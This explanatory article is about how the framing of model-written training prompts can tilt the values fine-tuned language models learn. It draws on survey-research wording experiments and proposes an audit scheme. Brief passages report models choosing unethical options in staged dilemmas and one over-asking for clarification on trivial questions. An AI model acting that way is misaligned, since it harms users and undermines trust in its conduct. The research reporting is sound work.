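# How the framing of generated training prompts shapes the values models learn

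## How model-written prompts train values, and where framing enters

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing (pretraining), then on far fewer examples so that it behaves as an assistant (post-training). Post-training includes values finetuning, which is training meant to change what the model prioritises in its answers, such as candour over tact, or a user's freedom over their safety. Each example pairs a prompt, the text a user might type, with one or more responses. People once wrote and ranked most of these examples, but language models now do much of that work. The model that writes the prompts is called the generator.

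Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added what it calls character training with Claude 3 in 2024, to give the model traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude wrote the user messages, wrote several responses to each, and ranked the responses. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, a long description of the values it wants Claude to have, and said that Claude uses it to produce conversations, responses and rankings for training future Claude models.

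Every written question has a framing, meaning the features of its presentation that could change without changing what is being asked. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that framing affects how people answer. If a model that generates training prompts tends to frame questions in particular ways, it will repeat those framings across thousands of prompts, and the model trained on them may learn a preference that nobody wrote into the specification.

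### From a specification to 5,000 examples

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) documents one current pipeline in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. The researchers adapted the pipeline from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). Their specification is Anthropic's constitution, which other researchers had already split into 211 tenets. A language model checked whether each tenet describes a single coherent disposition, whether a reader could recognise that disposition in one exchange, and whether an ordinary model could write the opposite behaviour without refusing. Of the 211 tenets, 106 passed. The researchers removed seven by hand and merged near-duplicates, which left 66.

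A model then condensed each of the 66 into a phrase of 10 to 25 words. Its instructions forbade balancing language that the source did not insist on, because other values in the set would supply the push in the other direction. Each phrase went into a short specification of its own, which makes that one value the assistant's highest priority, above the user's own requests. From there Qwen-3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, does the writing:

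1. It lists 100 domains of conversation in which the value matters.
2. It writes realistic and varied user prompts for each domain.
3. It answers each prompt with the specification in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message.
4. A filter discards pairs of poor quality and pairs whose response departs from the specification.
5. The remaining prompts and responses, 5,000 pairs for each value, become the training set.

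The training pairs don't include the specification. A model trained on them learns to give the kind of answer that another model gave when instructed to follow the specification, but without needing the instruction.

Commercial laboratories work similarly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude derive principles from the constitution, invent types of prompt and then scenarios for each principle, and write the prompts. A second pass rewrote each prompt to make it more lifelike. Claude answered under an added instruction, which the researchers deleted before training, and a fresh copy of Claude, given the relevant part of the constitution, rewrote the answer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar pipeline for Gemini 3 Flash in 2026, with an autorater (a model that grades text) as the last filter.

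Kutasov and colleagues also left out steps of the pipeline and tested the trained model in staged dilemmas that offer an unethical way to reach its goal. The model chose the unethical option in 2% of cases when they skipped rewriting the prompts, which is within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result, and in 19% when they skipped rewriting the responses. Most of what this training teaches therefore seems to come from the responses. But the prompt rewrite aimed at realism, so the comparison doesn't show how much slanted prompts would matter.

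### What training does with the examples

Supervised finetuning (SFT) raises the probability that the model assigns to the example response, given the prompt, but does not train the model to write the prompt itself. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues made one pass over each set of 5,000 examples in batches of 16, which made a little over 300 small adjustments to the model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two responses to each prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It widens the gap between their probabilities, measured relative to the model before DPO training. For their DPO runs, the same researchers drew 4,000 pairs per value from existing preference datasets, keeping only pairs that a judge model rated as clearly different on that value. DPO can widen the gap by making the chosen response more likely or the rejected one less likely. When Google DeepMind's team tried standard DPO, it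 mostly made the rejected responses less likely and did little to make the chosen ones more likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring method assigns each a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more frequent. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form, takes its rewards from a second model trained on preference data and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards, so the model learns little from a prompt that always draws the same answer. Reinforcement learning needs only prompts from the training set. Kutasov and colleagues have reused their SFT prompts in reinforcement learning, with similar effects, so a prompt's framing can influence the model even when the response first written for it isn't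 used in training.

### What "a model's values" means

Researchers in this field measure values by what a model writes, and make no claim about what, if anything, it cares about. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's value on a topic as its average stance across a set of prompts. The researchers asked a model 50 questions on each of 11 topics, sampled five responses to each question, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each response supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues use scenarios that force a choice between two actions, each recommended by a competing value, and have a judge model score what the model does. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) scores each response from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it),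 using more than 300,000 generated queries that set one value against another.

All of these are averages over some set of prompts, so rewording the test questions can change the measurement even if the model doesn't change. The size of a value tilt (a consistent shift toward or away from a value) is therefore defined only relative to a stated benchmark.

### One question, four wordings

One of the queries from Zhang and colleagues makes a convenient example. An internet company serves wealthy cities and low-income rural communities. Should it charge the poorer customers less? Social equity pulls one way and business effectiveness the other; Claude Opus 4 argued for equity-based pricing, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. Suppose a developer wants to train the value of social equity, and the generator could write any of these:

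- "Should an internet company charge rural customers less than city customers?"
- "How do we fix prices that shut poor rural families out?"
- "Our finance team says cheap rural plans will sink us. Should we drop them?"
- "I set prices for an internet company and the rural rates are due on Friday. What should I do?"

The question at issue is the same throughout. "How do we fix prices" presupposes that the present prices do harm, so it is a leading prompt in favour of equity. The finance team's warning leads against equity. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) told a generator to give prompts a political side using devices like these: slipping in a contested claim as fact, starting from one camp's premise, foregrounding one camp's facts, or appealing to an authority from one side. None of these devices needs loaded words, so a search for such words would miss many leading prompts.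 The Friday deadline favours neither side, but it turns a question about policy into a decision the user has to make. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) treats that change as a separate framing, alongside a forced choice, a request to argue one side, and a hypothetical.

Framing can enter at four places, the first of which is the instructions to the generator. Asking for situations in which equity matters can lead the generator to write about families shut out by high prices, and each such prompt may be sensible. But examples that are reasonable individually can together teach the wrong behavior. Google DeepMind's team found this when it tried to teach "appropriate agency" with examples in which the model asked users to clarify vague requests, and the trained model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". The team attributes this to too many examples of the form "if X then Y", which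 it says teach a model to always do Y.

Framing enters next through the prompt itself, because the generator has its own habits of phrasing even when its instructions are even-handed. It then enters through the response. An answer to "How do we fix prices" can go straight to remedies without asking whether the prices are wrong. Two responses can also reach the same verdict and teach different things. In one comparison by Kutasov and colleagues, every training response declined the unethical option. Training on plain refusals cut the rate of misconduct in testing from 22% to 15%, while training on refusals that were written under an added instruction and discussed the ethics more openly cut it to about 3%.

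The filter is the easiest place to overlook the effect of framing, because it writes no text. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 prompts on the pricing question: 250 favourable to equity, 500 neutral (including the Friday deadline) and 250 hostile. The filter keeps a pair only if the response clearly upholds equity. At invented pass rates of 90% for responses to favourable prompts, 36% for neutral and 18% for hostile, it keeps 225, 180 and 45 pairs. Half of the surviving prompts are then favourable and a tenth are hostile, although the generator wrote equal numbers of both.

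### The three links

For a generator's framing to change a trained model's values, three things have to be true:

1. The generator frames questions in regular ways.
2. Responses move with the framing.
3. Training carries that movement over to new questions.

Evidence for one of these is no evidence for the others, and no published study has yet tested all three in a single chain.

The least doubtful of the three claims is that generators have regular habits. Kutasov and colleagues print the complaints they gave Claude about its drafts. User messages opened with "Hi there", users introduced themselves by name, and messages were long and well organised, with more background than a real person would bother to supply. They also banned surnames and first names that kept recurring. These are habits of style, though, and a generator that overuses the name Chen doesn't necessarily favour a value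 such as equity.

Chalkidis scored answers from GPT 5.4 mini on a scale from -2 to +2, where negative scores favour more immigration. The mean was -0.78 when model-written prompts sought information from a pro-immigration standpoint, compared with -0.02 for neutral prompts and -0.04 for prompts from the restrictive side. Only the pro-immigration framing moved answers much from the neutral score.

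Most of the evidence on training comes from experiments that changed the answers but not the framing of the prompts. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of training answers that matched one demographic group's majority opinion. The trained models shifted toward the better-represented group even on survey questions that the training had not covered, though the shift was smaller there. Bhatia and colleagues compared two well-known training sets. They classed 72.3% of the sampled examples as neutral in WildChat, which records real users' conversations with a chatbot, and 67% as supportive in Alpaca, which a model generated. On immigration, a small Llama model became markedly more neutral after training on WildChat and more supportive after training on Alpaca. The two sets also differ in who wrote the responses, so this difference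 cannot be attributed to the model-written prompts alone. The researchers attribute WildChat's neutrality to the cautious responses of GPT-3.5, which answered its users.

### Data tilt and the transfer factor

A little bookkeeping keeps the links apart. Sort the prompts in a training set by framing. For each framing, take its actual share of the set, its share in a benchmark set, and the mean lean of the responses to it, on a scale from -1 (wholly against the value) to +1 (wholly for it). Then

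**data tilt = sum over framings of (actual share − benchmark share) × mean lean**

Data tilt is how far the examples already lean toward a value before any training. The formula is a bookkeeping tool and does not come from the studies above. The calculation below uses the shares left by the imaginary filter, the imaginary 1,000 prompts as the benchmark, and invented leans.

| Framing | Actual share | Benchmark share | Difference | Mean lean | Contribution |
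|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.6 | +0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.6 | +0.09 |
| Data tilt | | | | | +0.24 |

More than a third of the tilt comes from missing hostile prompts, so a reviewer who read only the prompts that remained would not find that part.

If the generator's mix matches the benchmark, every difference is zero and so is the data tilt. The data tilt is also zero if responses lean equally under every framing, because the differences always add up to zero and a constant lean cancels out. This is useful in values finetuning, where the developer deliberately steers all the responses toward the value, because the formula measures what the mix of framings adds without counting that intended push. For example, raising each lean in the table by 0.3 leaves the data tilt at +0.24.

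The data tilt depends heavily on the benchmark. Against a benchmark of 0.4 favourable, 0.4 neutral and 0.2 hostile, the same training set has a tilt of only +0.12. Real users' prompts, the obvious choice of benchmark, are slanted too. Among the opinion-seeking prompts on immigration that Chalkidis gathered from public chat logs, 44 leaned restrictive, 10 leaned expansive and 43 leaned neither way, and Chalkidis does not consider these proportions representative of real traffic. The developer has to decide whether a model should inherit its users' slant and set the benchmark accordingly.

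The last step runs from the data to the model:

**learned tilt = transfer factor × data tilt**

A transfer factor of 0.5 would turn the +0.24 imbalance into a learned tilt of +0.12. If the factor is zero, the model learns nothing from the imbalance. If it is above one, the model exaggerates the imbalance, and if it is below zero, the model moves the opposite way. Nobody knows the factor for framing in advance, and measuring it takes a controlled training comparison. Using a single factor is also a simplification, because the slant of favourable prompts might transfer more readily than the slant of hostile ones.

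The factor is also unlikely to be a fixed property of SFT or DPO. Li and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model on different documents before finetuning. One set of documents attributed certain cheese preferences to affordability, and the other attributed them to attachment to America. They then finetuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions in politics. What a model learns from a prompt set therefore depends partly on its earlier training.

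## What survey research found about wording, order and agreement

Survey researchers test framing with a split-ballot experiment. They write two versions of a question, give each version to a random half of a sample, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold much the same opinions, so a difference larger than sampling error comes from the wording.

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. In 1985, the list included "welfare" for some respondents and "assistance to the poor" for others. *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) reports that 19.3% of 719 people thought the country spent too little on welfare, while 64.7% of 762 people thought it spent too little on assistance to the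 poor. The gap is about 45 points, with a sampling error of about 4.5 points either way.

The experiment cannot show which figure is right. Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain why in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, a review of this literature. A researcher can check someone's stated hourly pay against a payslip, but there is no similar record for checking an opinion. Split ballots therefore test whether answers are consistent across wordings and usually leave open which wording is best, a limit that also applies to comparisons of training prompts.

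### Changing a word or phrase

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment with two questions about public speeches against democracy, one asking whether the United States should allow them and the other whether it should forbid them. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75% of respondents would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, even though not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "the 'forbid' phrasing makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose 1981 book is the standard collection of split-ballot experiments, found the same asymmetry, as did several later researchers.

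The welfare result has held up even better. The General Social Survey kept both wordings, and *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) compared them over 15 surveys and about 29,300 respondents. The gap was at least 38 points in every survey. The same surveys varied the wording of ten other spending items, and the table below shows seven of them with the welfare item. The last column gives the average difference in the share of people who answered "too little".

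| Wording with more support | Wording with less support | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance to the poor | Welfare | 43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 |
| Improving the condition of Blacks | Assistance to Blacks | 7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | 6.4 |
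| The environment | Improving and protecting the environment | 1.3 |
| Improving and protecting the nation's health | Health | 1.0 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | 0.1 |

The effect of a change in wording is hard to predict from the wordings alone. Asking about solving the problems of big cities, rather than giving them assistance, raised support by 26 points, but asking about improving and protecting the environment slightly lowered support. A list of loaded phrases is therefore a poor guide to how much a given prompt will change an answer.

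The crime item takes for granted that crime is rising, a presupposition like the one in "How do we fix prices that shut poor rural families out?" from the pricing example. Its advantage over "law enforcement" was 12.8 points in 1984 and 4.6 in 2004, after a decade in which American crime fell. Smith suggests that more people may have noticed the premise was false, but adds that there is no easy way to test this. If Smith is right, a presupposition works best on people who have no reason to doubt it.

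"Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may not be two framings of one question. One popular theory held that "welfare" is a code word for race. Smith's 1987 paper tested this by comparing answers on both items with answers to racial questions, and found that answers about the poor were as closely related to racial attitudes as answers about welfare. But in the 1984 survey, people who opposed welfare spending were more likely to think their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed spending on the poor were slightly less likely to think so. Smith concludes that "welfare" makes people think of waste and bureaucracy and that "the poor" mostly does not. Someone who wants to help poor people but distrusts the agencies that do it can consistently give different answers to the two questions. An auditor of training prompts will face the same difficulty, because a change of wording that looks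 like framing may have changed the question.

Kalton and Schuman compare three ways to ask about a proposal: "Do you favour X?", which leaves out the other side; "Do you favour or oppose X?", which mentions that there is one; and "Do you favour X or Y?", which says what it is. Adding "or oppose" generally made only a small difference to the answers, while naming the alternative often made a large one, though critics objected that this can bring in issues that were absent before. This suggests that adding "or not?" to a slanted training prompt will do little to balance it, and that the generator may have to state the actual case for the other side.

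### Earlier questions and the answers on offer

In 1950 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported an experiment with two questions, one asking whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to gather news and the other whether the Soviet Union should let American reporters do the same. Schuman and Presser later repeated the experiment, and *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) gives a breakdown of their results for 344 people. Support for admitting Communist reporters was 57% when that question came first and 76% when it came second. Support for American reporters in the Soviet Union was 83% when that question came first and 66% when it came second. These figures follow Smith's description in the text because the column headings in the breakdown appear to be reversed.

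Nearly everyone who would admit Russian reporters also wanted American reporters admitted, whichever question came first. The order effect came from people who would keep the Russians out. Of these, 40% wanted the Americans let in if they heard that question first, but only 22% did if they had just refused the Russians. This comparison is rough because the order also affected who refused. Smith attributes the pattern to a norm of even-handedness, in which people who have answered for one side feel bound to apply the same rule to the other.

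Other order effects have been harder to explain. Schuman and Presser asked about abortion for a woman who wants no more children, and about abortion when the child would have a serious birth defect. Approval in the first case was lower when the birth-defect question came before it. They proposed that people who had just approved of abortion for birth defects excluded that reason when they answered the more general question about a woman who wants no more children. But Smith found that approval dropped by about 13 points both among people who approved of abortion for birth defects and among people who did not, even though the second group had no such reason to exclude. Often question order has no effect, even when the questions are on closely related subjects.

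The order of the answer options usually matters less. In written questionnaires, people slightly favour the first option. Some early experiments in which an interviewer read the options aloud found an advantage for the last one, but a later set of four found a borderline significant gain of about 2% for the first.

Answer format can have much larger effects, even on matters of fact. In one telephone experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, interviewers asked whether family income was above a series of amounts. Some started at $5,000 and went up until the respondent said no. Others started at $25,000 and went down until the respondent said yes. With the first method, 37.5% of families reported incomes of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% with the second.

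Offering a middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 15 to 49 percentage points in one series of experiments and by 10 to 20 in another. In the second series, the additional neutral answers came proportionately from both sides, so the balance between supporters and opponents stayed the same. In two of three comparable experiments from the first series, the balance changed. Researchers therefore cannot assume that undecided people will split the same way as everyone else when the middle option is left out.

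People also give opinions they don't have. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws so obscure that few respondents, if any, could have heard of them, and 30% expressed a view. When the question explicitly offered "no opinion", 10% or fewer did. Asking first whether the respondent had an opinion typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. In most experiments this did not significantly change how the remaining answers divided, but it sometimes changed how strongly one opinion was associated with another.

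People take a list of answers as a guide to what their answer should be about. Schuman and Presser asked what people most want in a job. Offered five options, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. When people answered in their own words, only 21.3% and 1.8% gave the nearest equivalents, and almost 60% of answers fitted none of the five options. Men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when choosing from the list, but this difference disappeared when the question was open. Analysts often assume that the effects of wording cancel out when they compare groups, but in this case and several others they did not. A training prompt that asks the model to choose between two values resembles the list, because it excludes any third consideration the model might have raised.

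### Separating agreement from content

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The usual way to detect it is to put a statement to one half of the sample and its exact opposite to the other. Let c be the share of people whose own view matches the statement, and let a be the additional share who agree because of the format. If the format adds the same amount to both versions, then

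**agreement with the statement = c + a**

**agreement with the reversal = 1 − c + a**

Adding the two lines gives 1 + 2a, so a = (sum − 1)/2. Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2c − 1, so c = (difference + 1)/2. If 70% agree with the statement and 50% agree with its reversal, the sum is 120% and a is 10 points. The difference is 20 points, so c is 60%. With 500 people in each half of the sample, the estimate of a has a margin of error of about 3 points.

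Schuman and Presser ran this test with two statements about crime. One said that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness in the United States, and the other said the reverse. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% agreed with the first and 43.2% disagreed with the second. If the percentages leave out people with no opinion, 56.8% agreed with the second, so a majority agreed with each statement. The formulas give a value of 8.2 points for a and 51.4% for c, which is close to an even split.

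The value of a understates how many people agree indiscriminately, because some of them would have agreed anyway. If a fixed share of people instead agree with everything and the rest answer sincerely, that share is the sum of the two agreement rates minus 1, or twice a. In the crime experiment it is 16.4%, within the usual estimates of 10% to 20% of respondents. In the 70% and 50% example it is 20%, and 62.5% of the sincere respondents side with the statement, slightly more than the 60% from the first model. Which model is right cannot be determined from split-ballot totals, since both fit any such pair of percentages. It helps to give the same people both versions, as the psychologist Douglas Jackson did with a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes and a second version that reversed every statement. People who scored high on one should have scored low on the other, but the two scores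 had a high positive correlation.

Both models assume that the reversed statement is a true opposite of the original. Someone who thinks individuals and social conditions are equally to blame can sincerely disagree with both statements. If a tenth of the sample does so, the sum falls by 10 points and the estimate of *a* is 5 points too low. People who sincerely agree with both statements raise the estimate in the same way.

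The result can be misleading, as it is with Rugg's figures. At most 25% of respondents said yes to allowing the speeches, and 54% said yes to forbidding them. If "allow" is the statement and "forbid" is its reversal, the estimate of a is −10.5 points or lower, which would suggest that Americans had a habit of saying no. More likely, "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so respondents did not see the two questions as opposites.

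Negated items fail for the simpler reason that people overlook the "not". If the statement is "Internet companies should charge poor customers less" and the reversal is "Internet companies should not charge poor customers less", a person who misses the "not" answers the original statement a second time. If a share m of respondents do this, the estimate of a is too high by m × (c − ½). When 90% of people support the statement and 10% misread the reversal, the formula gives 4 points of acquiescence even if there is none. It also puts support at 86% instead of 90%. It is safer to write the reversal as a positive claim for the other side, as Schuman and Presser did, and then check that people treat the two as opposites.

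The formulas also assume that the format shifts answers equally in both directions. This assumption may fail for slanted prompts, as it did for Chalkidis's prompts on immigration.

Researchers disagree about how much precaution against acquiescence is worthwhile. In 1982 the dominant view among psychologists was that it hardly mattered in psychological tests, though Kalton and Schuman thought surveys might be different. A common precaution is to use equal numbers of statements and their reversals. This cancels the effect in the average, but it gives a person who agrees with everything a score in the middle of the scale, whatever that person thinks.

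Willem Saris and colleagues argued in 2010 for replacing agree/disagree scales with item-specific questions, whose answers describe the thing being measured. For example, a researcher would ask how much rural customers should pay, with answers from "much less than city customers" to "much more", instead of asking whether people agree that rural customers should pay less. To answer an agree/disagree item, people have to work out their own position and then translate it into a degree of agreement. An item-specific question removes the second step and gives them no statement to agree with. Framing can still affect the answers, as in the income experiment, where the starting point changed the result even though the questions used concrete amounts throughout.

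### Why wording changes answers

Jon Krosnick's explanation is that many people settle for an answer that is good enough because answering carefully is hard work. He calls this satisficing. In its weak form, people search their memory briefly and stop at the first acceptable answer. In its strong form, they skip the search and take a cue from the question, for instance by agreeing with it. Krosnick and Duane Alwin used the idea in 1987 to explain why the order of options affects answers. They proposed that people reading a list think hardest about the first options, while people listening to one remember the last. This fits the small advantage of the first option on paper, but not the four later experiments with spoken options, in which the first option did slightly better, if anything.

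Satisficing should be most common among people who find the task difficult or don't care about it, so wording should affect less educated people more. Rasinski (1988), in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, tested this using the General Social Survey experiments of 1984 to 1986. In 1984, changing "assistance to big cities" to "solving the problems of big cities" had a larger effect on the more educated group. It raised the share answering "too little" from 17.9% to 51.0% among people who had been to college, and from 30.0% to 49.3% among people who had not finished high school. On welfare in 1986, however, the wording effect was larger among high school graduates (46 points) than among people with college education (34 points). Low effort may well explain some acquiescence and some option-order effects, but it does not explain results like these well.

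John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people hold many, sometimes conflicting, considerations about an issue rather than a finished opinion, and answer survey questions by averaging the ones that come to mind. Suppose someone has ten thoughts about aid to the poor, six in favour and four against. If each counts as +1 or −1, the average is +0.2. A question about "the poor" might bring up four favourable thoughts and one unfavourable, which gives +0.6. A question about "welfare" might bring up two favourable and three unfavourable, which gives −0.2. Both answers are sincere and the person's ten thoughts haven't changed, but neither wording has to reveal their true opinion.

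The evidence for this account is encouraging but incomplete. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, used a 1989 pilot study to compare questions that framed issues differently. Support shifted in two of the four issue areas. Zaller also expected that giving people a frame would make their answers more stable over time, but found only modest evidence for this.

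A third possibility is that new wording changes what the question means to the person answering. Rasinski favours this view and, with Roger Tourangeau, divided answering into four steps: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant material, forming a judgment and reporting it. Wording can affect any of these steps. Evidence that wording sways educated people as easily as others counts against the older idea that it works by persuading people with weak opinions. But Rasinski acknowledges that the evidence for a change of meaning is indirect. This explanation is also hard to separate from the sampling account, because both predict that the word "welfare" will make people think of waste.

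The right fix for a training set depends on which explanation is correct. If the response model followed a leading prompt because it reasoned too little, the developer can have it reason further before it answers. If the prompt brought up considerations on only one side, the response has to supply the missing ones. If the new wording changed the question, the response should change too, and making the two responses match would teach the trained model to ignore what users ask.

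### Where the comparison with training breaks down

These experiments studied people, so at most they give a reason to expect that framing will also shift a model's responses. They tell us even less about what happens when a model is trained on those responses. Surveys are meant to measure opinions without changing them, so if the word "welfare" makes respondents think of waste, the result is lower measured support. In training, a slanted response becomes one of the examples used to change the model.

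Kalton and Schuman advise researchers to measure any important attitude with several questions that differ in form, wording and context. Averaging the answers can then cancel opposite errors. This may not work in training, because a model receives each response together with the prompt that produced it. If half the prompts lean one way and half the other, the model might learn a balanced view, or it might learn to agree with whichever side the user takes. Its answers, averaged across the prompts, would look the same in both cases.

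Survey researchers have occasionally studied how questions can change the people who answer them. Smith's 1982 paper describes a "propaganda effect", in which people base an answer on information from an earlier question. Its example is a question about whether the respondent knew that drunk drivers kill 50,000 Americans a year, followed by one about tougher penalties.

In the three experiments in *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 participants gave their views on genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places, read arguments for and against, and then gave their views again. Some considered whether to forbid the thing in question and others whether to allow it. Those who considered forbidding it moved further from their original position, whichever side they had started on. In the third experiment, they also judged the arguments for and against their own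 position more evenly. The wording therefore affected how much people took from the arguments and didn't simply push them toward one side. If something similar happens in training, a prompt's framing could change how strongly the model learns from a response as well as which way the response leans.

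## Finding and counting the framings in a prompt set

The first step of an audit is to find what share of the prompts favours the value, what share opposes it and what share does neither. A developer needs these shares to calculate a data tilt, and can find them with content analysis. In this method, social scientists define categories, have coders sort texts into them, and check that different coders sort the same text the same way. For training prompts, a coder can be a person or a language model.

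### A coding scheme

The auditor first fixes one value and one question at issue, because a prompt leans only relative to a value. The finance team's warning in the pricing example opposes equity but favours business effectiveness. The coder then fills in these fields for each prompt:

| Field | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Polarity | Whether the wording as a whole favours the value, opposes it or does neither |
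| Order | Which side's considerations come first and which come last |
| Options | Whether the prompt names one answer, several or none, and whether it leaves room for a middle course |
| Loaded terms | Words that carry a judgment, such as "gouging" or "handout", and which side uses them |
| Device | Presupposition, adopted premise, selective foregrounding or side-coded authority |
| Strength | How firmly the user holds the view: maybe, probably or certainly |
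| Form | Plain, negated or tagged ("..., isn't it?") |
| Request | Information, an opinion, a piece of writing or a decision |

Only polarity enters the data-tilt formula. The other fields help coders justify their choice, and they tell the developer what to change.

The grades of strength come from *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), which builds test prompts from statements at three levels of commitment, with and without a tag. *FramingQA* (2026) also separates plain from negated questions and records where the assumption appears in the question. Questions that begin "Don't you agree" need their own code because, as *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, it isn't always clear whether answering "yes" means agreement.

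The type of request matters because slant appears in a different place in each. In a request for information, the slant is in the wording. In a request for an opinion, it is usually in the view the user expresses. In a writing request, it is in the angle of the requested text, so a user who asks for a speech in favour of cheap rural plans is giving an instruction, not framing a question. Whether the prompt asks for an action is also worth recording, since this may affect what the model learns.

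The four devices are the ones that Chalkidis told a generator to use. These invented prompts show each of them in the pricing case:

| Device | What it does | Invented prompt | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | Embeds a contested claim in the request as a given | "Which towns lost the most residents because of the company's rural prices?" | For equity |
| Adopted premise | Starts from one side's view of the matter | "An internet company exists to earn a return for its owners. How should it price rural plans?" | Against equity |
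| Selective foregrounding | Puts one side's facts in front | "Six families on my road cancelled their internet this year and the library shuts at five. What should the company charge us?" | For equity |
| Side-coded authority | Appeals to a source, institution or person from one side | "The shareholders' association has a guide to rural pricing. What would our rates look like if we followed it?" | Against equity |

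Selective foregrounding is the hardest device to catch because every fact in the prompt may be true, and the slant comes from what the user leaves out. When a prompt uses several devices, the coder records them all but counts the prompt once under polarity.

Coders can also use the instructions that Chalkidis wrote for the generator as rules. One rule separates framing from topic by requiring that a slanted prompt stay slanted even when it asks about a mundane aspect of the subject. "How many rural families have no internet connection?" sounds sympathetic to equity only because the topic is hardship, so the coder marks it neutral. "How many rural families have these prices driven offline?" is slanted because it blames the prices. Even a question about billing dates would be slanted if it asked when the company that drove rural families offline sends out its bills. Another rule is that loaded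 terms from both sides don't cancel out, so a prompt that contains both "gouging" and "handouts" is not neutral unless it asks about the words themselves.

Coders will disagree about some phrases whatever the rules. In the same study, people read "the severity of climate change" as a claim that climate change is severe, although asking how severe something is doesn't presuppose an answer. "The burden of rural internet prices" would probably cause the same problem. The auditor has to choose a rule for such phrases, write it down and apply it to both sides.

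### People and models as coders

Chalkidis also tested whether coders can recover the slant that a generator intended, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On model-written prompts, kappa averaged 0.97 for two people and 0.88 for two models. These figures are probably an upper limit, because the instructions required one-sided prompts to be unambiguous, and a generator that slants prompts by habit will often do so more faintly. Coding of the request field is much less reliable. On real users' prompts, the two people reached a kappa of only 0.40 for requests for information and 0.27 for requests for opinions, mostly because they read questions that call for a value judgment as requests for facts.

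An audit can start with two people separately labelling the framing of a few hundred random prompts. They settle their disagreements, write a rule for each one, and then label a fresh sample. A model labels the fresh sample too, and if its errors are tolerable, it labels the whole set. Neither the people nor the model should see the responses, the generator's name or its instructions. A response that upholds equity makes its prompt look favourable to equity, so anyone who reads both may label the prompt based on the response.

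In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) followed similar steps to find political prompts in public chat logs. Two people labelled 1,000 prompts, and a third settled their 36 disagreements. With the best of several sets of instructions, GPT-4 matched 94.7% of the labels, and the researchers then ran it on about 408,000 prompts. High agreement was easy to reach because only 75 of the 1,000 prompts were relevant and another 80 were borderline. A coder that called everything irrelevant would have matched between 84.5% and 92.5% of the labels, depending on how the borderline cases counted. An auditor therefore needs to know both sensitivity, the share of leading prompts that the coder marks as leading, and specificity, the share of other prompts that it leaves unmarked.

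A coder from the generator's own model family is a particular risk, because both models may treat a habit they share as ordinary English. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write pairs of articles on political topics, one Democratic and one Republican, and then had each model choose between its own two articles without being told how they were produced. All seven chose the Democratic article more often, from 52% of the time for Cohere's model to 76% for Microsoft's Phi-4. The study measured preference rather than coding accuracy, but a coder that prefers one side's articles may also be less likely to notice that side's framing.

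Agreement between model coders is weak evidence that they are right, even when the models come from different companies. When Röttger and colleagues had eight models from four families write about 212 issues under neutral descriptions, the models leaned in very similar directions.

Mirror-image prompts give a more direct check. The auditor rewrites some leading prompts to lean equally far the other way (for example, by replacing the shareholders' association with a rural customers' association) and compares how often the coder catches each version. Suppose a set matches its benchmark, with 25% favourable, 50% neutral and 25% hostile prompts, and the coder catches 90% of the hostile prompts but only 60% of the favourable ones. The measured shares are then 22.5% hostile and 15% favourable. With the leans from the earlier table (+0.6 and −0.6), the formula gives a data tilt of −0.045, although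 the true tilt is zero.

Human annotators also make mistakes. Kennedy and colleagues' annotators identified an article's intended slant only 75% of the time, although the models had written the articles to be partisan. It makes sense to recruit annotators from both sides of the question and to report where they disagree.

### Scan, cluster and autorate

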